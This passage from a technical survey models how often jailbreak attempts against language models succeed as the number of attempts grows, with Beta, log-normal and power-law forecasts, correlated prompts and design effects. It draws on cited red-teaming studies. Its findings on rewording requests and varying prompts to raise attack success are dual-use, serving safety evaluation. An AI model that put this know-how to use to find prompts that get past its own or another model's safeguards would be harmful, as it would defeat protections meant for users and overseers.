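Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiment with the 19 substances, because it would have required releasing material with possible harmful uses. They tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Here p was the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word.

The forecasts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall in p ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no consistent trend by model size. These are worst-case figures from evaluation sets of only 44 prompts, so the "tail" was nearly a quarter of the scores. Still, the errors were in the opposite direction from the method's upward bias. Over these ranges, the highest ψ grew faster than log n and therefore faster than √(log n).

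Two faults can cause such a shortfall. The tail may be heavier than exponential, so that log S curves upwards. Alternatively, the deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, and a curve fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example of the second fault from a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, and a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

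With larger evaluation sets, whether the estimate was too high or too low depended on the score. The next table shows the average error when the deployment was ten times the size of the evaluation set. Positive numbers are overestimates, and one unit is how much the score rises when prompts become about 2.7 times rarer. If the tail were exactly exponential, the average error would be 0.79.

| Score | 1,000 evaluation prompts | 5,000 evaluation prompts |
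|---|---|---|
| Detoxify toxicity, on the ψ scale | 1.09 | 2.46 |
| Offensive first word, on the ψ scale | −2.53 | 0.35 |
| Average improbability of the response's words | 1.71 | 0.83 |

The third score, which doesn't measure harm, came close to the exponential value with 5,000 prompts. The forecast for offensive first words changed from a clear underestimate to a slight overestimate as the evaluation set grew. For Detoxify, the forecast was too high at both sizes, which suggests a tail lighter than exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores flatten near a ceiling, though their further checks did not confirm it. Zhou's mostly negative values of ξ also suggest a tail lighter than exponential. The two scales are comparable because ψ and the logit are nearly equal for scores close to 1.

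Retraining a model can also change the growth law. Safety training that reduces every risk score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the tail, but other training can. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make the straight-line forecast accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst prompts far less effective. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

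*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the probability that a behaviour exceeds a chosen level of severity under a specified distribution of prompts. The paper applies its method, RARETRAP, which needs no access to a model's weights, to ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. The behaviour it tests is excessive consumption of computing resources, so the results don't establish how the tails of harm scores behave.

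## What happens when an attempt simply succeeds or fails?

With a yes-or-no judge, the expected maximum harm score over N attempts is the probability that at least one succeeds. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper about generating computer code, likewise defines the share of programming problems that a model solves in k tries as the expected maximum of k yes-or-no scores. In red-teaming, this quantity is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once when a team makes N attempts at each.

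ASR@N levels off, like the expected maximum on any capped scale, instead of growing like √(log n). How quickly it levels off depends on how often individual requests succeed.

### One request, then many

Suppose that each attempt at a particular request succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for sampling the worst fraction p of responses. The probability that all N fail, (1 − p)ᴺ, shrinks exponentially as N grows. If the team changes the wording between attempts, p is an average over wordings, whereas an elicitation probability belongs to one fixed prompt.

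Requests differ in p, and ASR@N averages over them:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ].

The surviving share, E[(1 − p)ᴺ], is the expected share of requests that still have no success after N attempts. It is an average of exponentials, which usually falls more slowly than a single exponential. For example, if half of the requests succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half on 0.2%, the surviving share falls quickly at first, then slowly once most of the remaining requests are from the second half.

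| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | ASR@N | ASR@N if every p were 10.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 2% | 46% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 59% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The curve slows because the easy requests run out. ASR@N rises only from 51% to 55% between 20 and 50 attempts, so a team that stopped there could easily conclude that it was levelling off. It climbs another 34 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

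The last column shows the error from applying 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ to the average success rate. By Jensen's inequality, this shortcut never underestimates ASR@N, and it overestimates it whenever requests differ in success rate and N is above 1. The ranking of two campaigns can also reverse as N grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attack methods on the same model and found that one had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate at 15.

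### When averaging produces a power law

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues reported that −log(ASR@N) fell roughly as a power of N for most of the models they tested. (When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the surviving share.) Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because each request on its own should follow an exponential. They checked each of the 159 requests in the 2024 data and confirmed that all of them did, so the power law had to come from how p varies between requests.

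After N attempts, most of the surviving requests have a p below about 1/N, since much easier ones have almost certainly succeeded. The surviving share therefore depends on how many requests have such a small p. Suppose that near zero the density of p is Cp^(b−1), for positive constants C and b. For large N, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to exp(−Np), and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) obtains the result in two lines by substituting z = Np:

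surviving share ≈ ∫ exp(−Np) Cp^(b−1) dp = CN^(−b) ∫ exp(−z) z^(b−1) dz = CΓ(b) N^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a constant. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the surviving share is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a converse, that under mild regularity conditions ASR@N can follow a power law with exponent b only if the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. If very small values of p are too scarce, the surviving share falls faster. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that it falls faster than any power of N when the density near zero is at most a multiple of exp(−c/p^a), for some positive a and c.

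Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data because its ASR@N rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the available attempts, so there were no hard requests to slow the curve.

The exponent therefore depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear so often because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. Neither reason guarantees that another list of requests will have the same exponent, or follow a power law at all.

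### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

A team that has made n attempts per request can estimate ASR@N for any N up to n without assuming anything about p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard estimator, which is the fraction of all possible sets of N attempts that contain at least one success. For a request with two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 19%. When N is larger than n, the team has too few attempts to form a set of N, so it has to extrapolate.

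The simplest extrapolation estimates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, using each request's observed success rate for p. This fails for hard requests. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts would then be zero, although the true chance of at least one success is 99.3%.

Another common method fits a straight line to the success rate on log scales. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and that some points are much more precise than others. The true curve also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only beyond the range the team has measured.

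Both Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). They choose α and β to make the observed success counts as probable as possible, so a request with no successes still counts as evidence of a small p. Averaging over the distribution gives

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

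where B is the beta function. The surviving share eventually follows a power law with exponent α.

Under this model, after j failures at a randomly chosen request, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). For one of Feng and colleagues' fits to Llama-3.1-8B, with α = 0.54 and β = 16.16, this probability is 3.2% at the first attempt and 0.46% after 100 failures. The slowdown occurs because a long run of failures is evidence that the request was hard from the start, not because the request has become safer.

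For their main forecasts, Feng and colleagues use the fitted α and start from the success rate measured at n attempts:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 30% of requests survive 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 9.5% with α = 0.5 and 19% with α = 0.2. Under this formula, reducing the surviving share tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts when α is 0.5 and 100,000 times as many when it is 0.2, so a small error in α can greatly change the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a distant target.

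They tested the method on 159 requests, using 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 at random as a pilot and forecast ASR@1000. The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was about 6, while the simplest extrapolation had an average error of 12.04. The forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two. A Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12, and the other three tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1.

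This is good evidence for extrapolating tenfold on the same list of requests. But in half of the combinations the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, where an error of a few points can be a large relative error in the surviving share. In one case the true rate was 98.7% and the forecast was 96.4%. The forecast was off by only 2.3 points, but it put the surviving share at 3.6% instead of 1.3%, nearly three times the true value.

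### An exponential bend, or a short list of requests?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a form that combines a power law with exponential decay:

surviving share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × exp(−μN).

It applies when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of success, p_min. Each request then survives N attempts with probability at most (1 − p_min)ᴺ, and μ is −log(1 − p_min). If p_min is zero, so is μ, and only the power law remains.

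The exponential factor is easy to miss in a pilot. With p_min = 0.1%, the factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and about 0.00005 at 10,000.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments, models followed the power law when there was no attack or only a weak one. Under a stronger attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B departed sharply from the law, while the curve for a version of GPT-4.5 stayed close to it. Their explanation is that a strong attack on a weaker model gives even the safest requests an appreciable chance of success.

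The same bend can appear even when the wider population of requests has no minimum success probability. Biroli (2026) points out in *Escaping Alignment* that a finite list always has a hardest request. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, it makes up almost all of the surviving share. The share is then approximately (1 − p)ᴺ divided by the number of requests, which falls exponentially with N whatever the shape of the full distribution.

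Biroli measured the local exponent, the value of b for which the surviving share falls like N^(−b) at a given N, on 400 requests to Qwen2.5-3B. It rose to about 2, then jumped to around 100 when the hardest request came to make up most of the surviving share. Biroli also computed the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the curve expected for a very large population until its own hardest request dominated, which happened at a larger N for larger subsets.

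This shows that a short list can produce the bend, but not that one produced the bends Halder and colleagues saw, because Biroli's subsets came from a different experiment. Repeating Halder and colleagues' measurements with longer lists would help separate the explanations. It would suggest that the finite list caused the bend if the bend moved to larger N as the list grew, and that the minimum is real if the bend stayed at the same N. A judge that wrongly flags a few responses to every request would also create a minimum, and a human audit suggests that this happened with the hardest requests in Biroli's data.

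### Success rates that are nearly log-normal

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, −log p is approximately normal across requests, so p is approximately log-normal. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are roughly those with −log p above log N. Under a Beta distribution, −log p has an exponential tail, so the share above log N falls as a power of N. Under a log-normal distribution, the tail is normal, so the share falls increasingly steeply, with a local exponent that grows roughly in proportion to log N. The choice between exponential and normal tails also arose in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but there it concerned the most dangerous prompts rather than the requests least likely to succeed.

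The table shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. The second column gives the surviving share if −log p has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.76, close to Biroli's estimates for Qwen2.5-7B. The third gives the share for a Beta distribution (α ≈ 0.46, β ≈ 13) chosen to match the second column at ten and 100 attempts.

| Attempts per request | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
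| 10 | 77% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

At 10,000 attempts, the surviving shares differ by a factor of 11, although the success rates differ by only about four percentage points. The Beta forecasts of ASR@N are too low in this example, like most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts. That agreement is suggestive, but other departures from a Beta distribution could also make the forecasts too low.

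Biroli's measurements support a drifting exponent. With the stricter of two judges on Qwen2.5-7B, the local exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The log-normal model's values at the same points were 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63. A true power law would have a constant exponent at large N. The hardest request can't explain the drift, because no single request made up more than half of the surviving share at these values of N.

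The main test used the same 400 requests on two Qwen2.5 models. Biroli fitted the forecasting models on at most 100 variants of each request and forecast the surviving share for up to 10,000 variants. He then checked the forecasts against a separate run with one response per variant. The next table gives the average error in log₁₀ of the surviving share.

| Model | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
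| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.29 |

An error of 0.09 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta errors correspond to factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The log-normal form also had smaller errors with stricter labels, and when Biroli fitted the forms on half of the requests and forecast the other half. In the second test, both forms had large errors on the 3B model with the more lenient judge (0.46 for the log-normal and 0.59 for the Beta), because one or two requests dominated the tail.

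The log-normal fit used 300 responses per variant, or 30,000 attempts per request, so a pilot of 100 single attempts can't be expected to match its accuracy. For the 3B model, the two forms were also equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They differed only when the surviving share of requests fell below one in 1,000, which is less than half a request on a list of 400. A developer who needs ASR@N only to the nearest percentage point would see no difference there. For the 7B model, the forms differed within a few hundred attempts, while many requests were still surviving.

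All of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. The log-normal form has done better than the Beta form in a direct comparison, but so far only in one researcher's experiments.

### Requests that never succeed

Some requests may never succeed, however many attempts a team makes. Neither a Beta nor a log-normal distribution allows for this, because both give every request a positive p, so ASR@N eventually approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests have p = 0, for example because a filter always blocks them. This group is called a point mass at zero. The forecast becomes

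ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)),

which levels off at 1 − π.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such a point mass because so many requests had no success in 100 attempts. Their fit did not match even the success rates they had measured at 100 attempts, and they drew no conclusion about larger N.

A pilot of 100 attempts per request can't distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. Suppose that 40 of 100 requests never succeed in the pilot and the other 60 succeed easily. If p is zero for all 40, ASR@N stays at 60%. If p is one in 10,000 for each of them, ASR@N reaches 85% at 10,000 attempts and nearly 100% at 100,000. Even in the second case, there is a 67% chance that all 4,000 pilot attempts on those 40 requests would fail.

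Leaving such requests out is worse. Biroli treats them as censored, meaning we know only that their p is small. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping requests with fewer than three successes instead roughly doubled the estimated typical success probability, from about 6% to 13%.

Longer runs don't always show which form is right. In a further test on 200 requests to Qwen2.5-3B, 86 never succeeded in 1,950 attempts under the stricter judge, and 135 never did when both judges had to agree. Under those labels, the log-normal, Beta and power-law forecasts were all within 0.04 of the measured surviving share on the log₁₀ scale. So many requests were left that the surviving share hardly changed, so the test could not show which form would be right after more attempts.

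### What 100 attempts per request can forecast

A pilot of 100 attempts per request gives ASR@N directly for any N up to 100. To estimate ASR@N for 1,000 attempts on the same requests, the Beta form is a reasonable choice if most requests have had at least one successful attempt. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate will be off by a few percentage points, more often too low than too high. If many requests have had no success, the team should give a range rather than a single estimate, with the lower end calculated as if attempts on those requests never succeed.

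A forecast for harmful requests in general has a further error because the list of requests is only a sample. With 159 randomly chosen requests and a true ASR@N of 80%, this error can have a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points, about twice the average forecasting error that Feng and colleagues found. A longer list can reduce this error, but more attempts at each request cannot bring it much below the level set by the differences between requests.

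At 10,000 attempts, the forecast depends mainly on the assumed distribution of p near zero. Checking that assumption directly takes far more than 100 attempts per request, because you need about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

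## What changes when attempts are correlated?

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. A team may fill one template with 50 topics, reword one request 25 times, or sample one prompt 1,000 times. Attempts this similar tend to succeed or fail together.

The maximal inequality still holds when attempts are correlated, because its proof doesn't assume independence, but the worst score can grow more slowly with n than the inequality allows. In the extreme case, all n attempts are copies of one attempt, and the expected maximum stays at μ. Most campaigns fall between this case and full independence.

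### A shared part in every score

A simple model of partial dependence splits each score into a part that the whole campaign shares and a part that belongs to one attempt:

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

Here Z and all the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Every score therefore has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two scores have correlation ρ. Z might represent how well the campaign's only template works against the model. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) gives the same structure, a shared normal variable plus an independent maximum, for normal scores whose joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

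Because Z raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount, the attempt with the largest εᵢ has the largest score:

Mₙ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) max εᵢ.

Z is zero on average, so the expected maximum is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent attempts. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, the expected maximum is 0.707 × 3.24 = 2.29. About 56 independent attempts would have the same expected maximum, so the effective number of attempts is about 56. The table gives the effective number for other correlations.

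| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 1,000 attempts | Effective number, 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 570 | 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 10 |

When attempts are correlated, the effective number of attempts becomes a smaller share of the actual number as the campaign grows. The effective number grows roughly like n^(1−ρ), because √(1 − ρ) × √(2 log n) equals √(2 log(n^(1−ρ))). With ρ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in attempts should multiply the effective number by about 32, and in the table it increases about 36-fold.

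The shared part also makes the maximum vary more between campaigns that use different templates. Its variance is ρ plus (1 − ρ) times the variance for independent attempts. With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.75 for 1,000 attempts and 0.73 for a million, compared with 0.35 and 0.25 under independence. It never falls below √ρ, or 0.71, because more attempts with the same template don't average out Z. Repeated campaigns with that template share the same Z, so their maxima can agree closely and all be too low.

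A team that wants a 95% chance of at least one score above 4σ needs 95,000 independent attempts. If all the attempts share one Z and ρ is 0.5, the team needs about 5 trillion, because the campaign has to succeed even when Z is unusually low. Splitting the attempts evenly between ten templates, each with its own independent Z, cuts the total to about 20 million. With 100 templates, it falls to about 500,000.

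### Why a mean and a maximum lose different amounts

Survey statisticians have long corrected for this kind of dependence when they estimate averages. If a sample consists of clusters of m observations, and two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the sample mean is larger than under independence by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size for the mean is the sample size divided by this factor. Kaur applies the correction to benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a fairly small number of templates and paraphrase families. With a correlation of 0.1, families of ten give a design effect of 1.9. Families of 25 give 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

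The same correction is much too severe for a maximum. The next table divides 1,000 normal scores into families of equal size. Scores within a family have correlation 0.5, and scores in different families are independent.

| Design | Expected maximum | Effective number for the mean | Effective number for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family of 1,000 | 2.29 | 2 | 56 |
| 10 families of 100 | 2.97 | 20 | about 400 |
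| 100 families of 10 | 3.19 | 182 | about 800 |
| 1,000 families of 1 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Averaging cancels the individual parts of the scores but leaves the parts shared within each family, so after the first few attempts in a family, the team learns almost nothing more about the mean by adding others. The maximum can still rise, because every attempt is another chance of a large individual part, even in a family the team has already sampled many times.

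Even for the worst score, the effective number of independent attempts depends on which quantity is being estimated. In the single family of 1,000, the chance of at least one score above 4σ is about 1.2%, compared with 3.1% for 1,000 independent attempts. About 370 independent attempts would give the same 1.2% chance, but only 56 would give the same expected maximum. Correlation reduces the effective number less at 4σ because when one of two normal scores with correlation 0.5 exceeds that level, the other seldom does.

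Yes-or-no results need similar care. Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation for variances, so using the reduced sample size in the formula for a clean result gives only a rough guide. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution.

For example, suppose a team sends 300 prompts, in 30 families of ten, to a model with a harm rate of 1%, and outcomes in the same family have correlation 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the chance of finding no harm would be 4.9%. The beta-binomial model, which accounts for the correlation, gives 12%. Dividing 300 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of 158 prompts and a 20% chance of finding no harm, which overstates the effect of the correlation. Under the beta-binomial model, the team would need 43 families, or 430 prompts, to bring the chance below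 5%.

A correlation of 0.1 between yes-or-no outcomes can correspond to a much higher correlation between the underlying graded scores. For example, if two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, and success means scoring in the top 1%, the yes-or-no outcomes have a correlation of only about 0.12.

### Limits from pairwise correlations

In a real campaign, some pairs of attempts have much more in common than others. If the scores are normally distributed and a team knows the range of the correlations, it can still bound the expected maximum by comparing the campaign with a simpler one.

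Let X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ be two sets of jointly normal scores with mean 0, and suppose that Xᵢ and Yᵢ have the same variance for every i. Slepian's inequality states that if

E[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²] ≤ E[(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)²] for every pair i and j,

then

P(max Xᵢ > t) ≤ P(max Yᵢ > t) for every t.

When the variances are equal, a smaller squared difference means a higher correlation, so raising correlations cannot raise the chance of a high maximum. *Some Comparisons for Gaussian Processes* notes that this result, Slepian's inequality, often can't be applied in practice because it requires exactly equal variances. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality drops that requirement but reaches a weaker conclusion, that E[max Xᵢ] ≤ E[max Yᵢ]. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) explains that, of two sets of scores, the one with larger distances between its members has the larger expected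 maximum.

Suppose that 1,000 standard normal scores have pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. Their expected maximum lies between 2.29, the shared-part model's value at ρ = 0.5, and 2.90, its value at ρ = 0.2. The effective number of attempts is therefore between 56 and about 320, whatever the pattern of correlations within that range.

A few near-duplicates would make the lower limit useless, because the highest correlation would then be close to 1. Chu and Raginsky give a lower bound with the same weakness: a constant times a√(log n), where a is the smallest distance between any two scores. (The distance between two scores is the square root of their expected squared difference.) Sudakov's inequality avoids the problem by counting only attempts that are clearly different. In the form given by *Minoration via Mixed Volumes and Cover's Problem for General Channels* (2020), it reads

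E[Mₙ] ≥ c × l × √(log P_l) for every distance l > 0.

P_l is the packing number, the largest number of attempts a team can pick so that every two are more than l apart. The constant c is positive and is the same for all normal scores. Adding 900 near-copies to 100 distinct attempts hardly changes P_l and so hardly changes this guarantee.

The inequality leaves c unspecified, but the Sudakov–Fernique inequality gives a numerical bound. If 100 of the 1,000 attempts have pairwise correlations of at most 0.2, their expected maximum is at least √0.8 × 2.51, or 2.24. Including the other 900 attempts can't lower the maximum. A team can use this argument to show that a campaign with many duplicates still contains enough variety, provided its scores are close to jointly normal.

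### Dependence between neighbouring attempts

Suppose a team makes each prompt by lightly editing the previous one, without looking at the scores. Neighbouring attempts are very similar, but attempts far apart in the sequence may have little in common. This kind of correlation can be much less harmful to the estimate than correlation from a part shared by the whole campaign.

Let K(n) be the correlation between normal scores n places apart, and suppose that it depends only on n. Berman's condition, from 1964, is that

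K(n) log n → 0 as n grows.

Under Berman's condition, the maximum has the same limiting distribution as for independent scores, with the same shift and scaling. The condition involves a logarithm because the maximum of n independent scores has a standard deviation that shrinks like 1/√(log n). Attempts spread over a sequence of length n share something like a common part with standard deviation √K(n). This common part becomes negligible only if √K(n) shrinks faster than 1/√(log n), as the condition requires.

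When K(n) tends to zero more slowly, the common part causes most of the variation in the maximum between campaigns. Li and Muirhead (2026), in *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process*, prove that, if K(n) also decays regularly enough, the maximum varies like a normal variable with a standard deviation of about √K(n). In the original 1970s version of this theorem, the centre of the distribution also shrinks by a factor of √(1 − K(n)), as in the shared-part model. At the boundary, where K(n) log n tends to a positive constant, the limit combines the two kinds of variation. The ratio of the maximum to √(2 log n) still tends to 1 whenever K(n) tends to zero, a fact that Li and Muirhead also use. The square-root-of-log rate therefore still holds if the dependence fades as n grows, although a constant correlation lowers it.

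These are statements about very large n. Suppose each score is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh normal noise. Scores 100 places apart then have a correlation of 0.00003, and Berman's condition holds easily. But when a score exceeds 3.24σ, the expected maximum of 1,000 independent attempts, the next one also exceeds it 42% of the time, compared with 0.06% for independent scores. High scores still cluster at 1,000 attempts, so the campaign is equivalent to clearly fewer than 1,000 independent attempts, even though the difference vanishes in the limit.

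For some kinds of dependence, the clusters of high scores never disappear. The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures their effect. Choose a level uₙ so that, on average, τ of the n attempts exceed it. As n grows, the chance that no attempt exceeds uₙ tends to exp(−τ) if the attempts are independent, and to exp(−θτ) if they have extremal index θ. The maximum of the dependent attempts therefore grows like that of θn independent ones, and, as Lebedev (2020) explains in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, scores above a high level come in clusters averaging 1/θ in size.

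For example, if a team sends every prompt five times under greedy decoding, its 1,000 attempts contain only 200 different scores, so θ is 1/5. If those scores are independent and standard normal, the expected maximum is 2.75, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 independent scores. The edited-prompt sequence has θ = 1 because its clusters of high scores shrink to single scores at extremely high levels. In the shared-part model with a fixed positive ρ, θ is 0 because the effective number of attempts, as a fraction of n, falls toward zero as n grows.

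Cluster sizes also give a rough estimate of a finished campaign's effective size. If 20 high-scoring responses come from only eight template families, the average cluster has 2.5 responses, so at that score level the campaign is equivalent to one with about 40% as many independent attempts. The estimate is imprecise with so few clusters, and it may not hold at higher score levels.

### How alike are real red-team prompts?

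Large collections of attacks can contain far fewer ideas than prompts. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that take both images and text, has nearly 30,000 prompts but only 7,826 different intents. Automated attackers can also become less varied with training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that trained attackers kept only 61% to 63% of their initial diversity while their success rate rose.

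Both papers measure the similarity of texts rather than the correlation of harm scores. *PHANTOM* groups prompts whose texts are more similar than a chosen threshold and counts all but one in each group as redundant, so the redundancy rate depends on the threshold. The measure can also fail completely when the harmful content is mainly in the image. *PHANTOM* leaves out one such attack strategy because comparing the text alone would make nearly all its prompts look identical.

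Prompts can also have nearly the same meaning and very different scores. Angell and colleagues obtained 25 rewordings of each harmful request. These generally kept the original meaning, but the probability of a harmful response often shifted by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for one request.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
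| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The last column shows the most extreme of 25 results, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. The estimates for the original wordings on Phi-4 and Llama are too small to check with 10,000 direct samples. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful responses appeared after fewer samples.

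A team that removed near-duplicates by meaning could therefore discard its most dangerous prompt. But the experiment does not show that rewordings are as good as new requests, because Angell and colleagues do not report how strongly results are correlated across rewordings of the same request.

Repeated responses to one prompt probably have more in common than rewordings do. For rare yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation has a simple meaning. If the harm rate is μ, then once one response in a cluster is harmful, another is harmful with probability

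μ + ρ(1 − μ),

which is close to ρ when μ is small. Kaur points out that Anthropic's test of Claude 2 sampled five responses to each of its 328 prompts, and that in one of the four flagged cases about half of the responses showed the problem. If that case were typical, ρ would be about 0.5. With a harm rate of 1% and a beta-binomial model, five responses to one prompt would then be worth only about 2.3 independent attempts for the purpose of finding any harm.

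One prompt is far too little evidence for a general estimate. The model card also reports the number of flagged prompts, not flagged responses, so the harm rate among all 1,640 responses can't be calculated from it. None of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed gives enough information to estimate ρ.

### New prompts or repeated samples?

A team with a fixed number of attempts can send many prompts once each or fewer prompts several times. Suppose that it draws k prompts independently and samples m responses to each. If p is the elicitation probability of a random prompt, the chance of finding no harmful response is

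(E[(1 − p)ᵐ])ᵏ.

For a fixed total of km attempts, this chance is smallest when m is 1, because E[(1 − p)ᵐ] is at least (1 − E[p])ᵐ by Jensen's inequality, as with ASR@N. If new prompts take no extra effort, a team that wants to find at least one harmful response should use each prompt only once.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10% and the others have a probability of zero. The average harm rate is then 0.1%, and the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.1.

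| Design for 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 48% |
| 10 prompts, 100 responses each | 10% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 responses | 1% |

Sampling ten responses per prompt modestly reduces the team's chance of success, but sampling 100 eliminates nearly all of it. After 100 failures, a prompt is almost certainly one of the harmless ones, so further responses to it are wasted.

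The advantage of variety can be much larger. For the request in the earlier table, Llama's estimated probability with the original wording implies that 1,000 repeats would have about a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful response. One response to each of the 25 rewordings would have at least a 28% chance, because the most dangerous rewording is among them, and the team wouldn't need to know which one it was.

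However, a person may need several minutes to write a new prompt, while another response takes seconds. Suppose that writing a prompt takes as long as generating ten responses, and the team has time for the equivalent of 1,000 responses in total. With one response per prompt, it can try 90 prompts and has about a 9% chance of success in the example. With 11 responses per prompt, it can try only 47 prompts, but its chance is 28%, which is close to the best possible for any split. Angell and colleagues make a similar point about automated attacks, which often use a lot of compute to search for prompts and then sample each one only once.

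The best split for estimating the average harm rate follows from the design effect. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the variance of the estimate for a given budget is smallest when

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this gives between nine and ten responses per prompt, close to the 11 that work best for finding harm. With ρ = 0.5, it gives about three. A pilot with two responses per prompt is enough to estimate ρ, provided it yields enough harmful responses to measure how often both responses to a prompt are harmful.

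To estimate the worst-query risk, a team needs to repeat each prompt many more times, because it has to measure each prompt's elicitation probability. But if all the prompts come from one template, the team will learn precisely how dangerous that template is and almost nothing about other templates.

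## What changes when each attempt depends on earlier results?

In every campaign described so far, the team could have written all its prompts before seeing any scores. Many red-teamers instead read a response, guess why the attempt failed and change the next prompt. In such an adaptive campaign, the worst score can rise much faster than √(log n), but only under certain conditions.

### Where the bound fails

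Suppose a team uses earlier results to choose its prompts, but the next score always has mean μ and variance proxy σ², whatever has happened before:

E[exp(λ(Xᵢ − μ)) | earlier results] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

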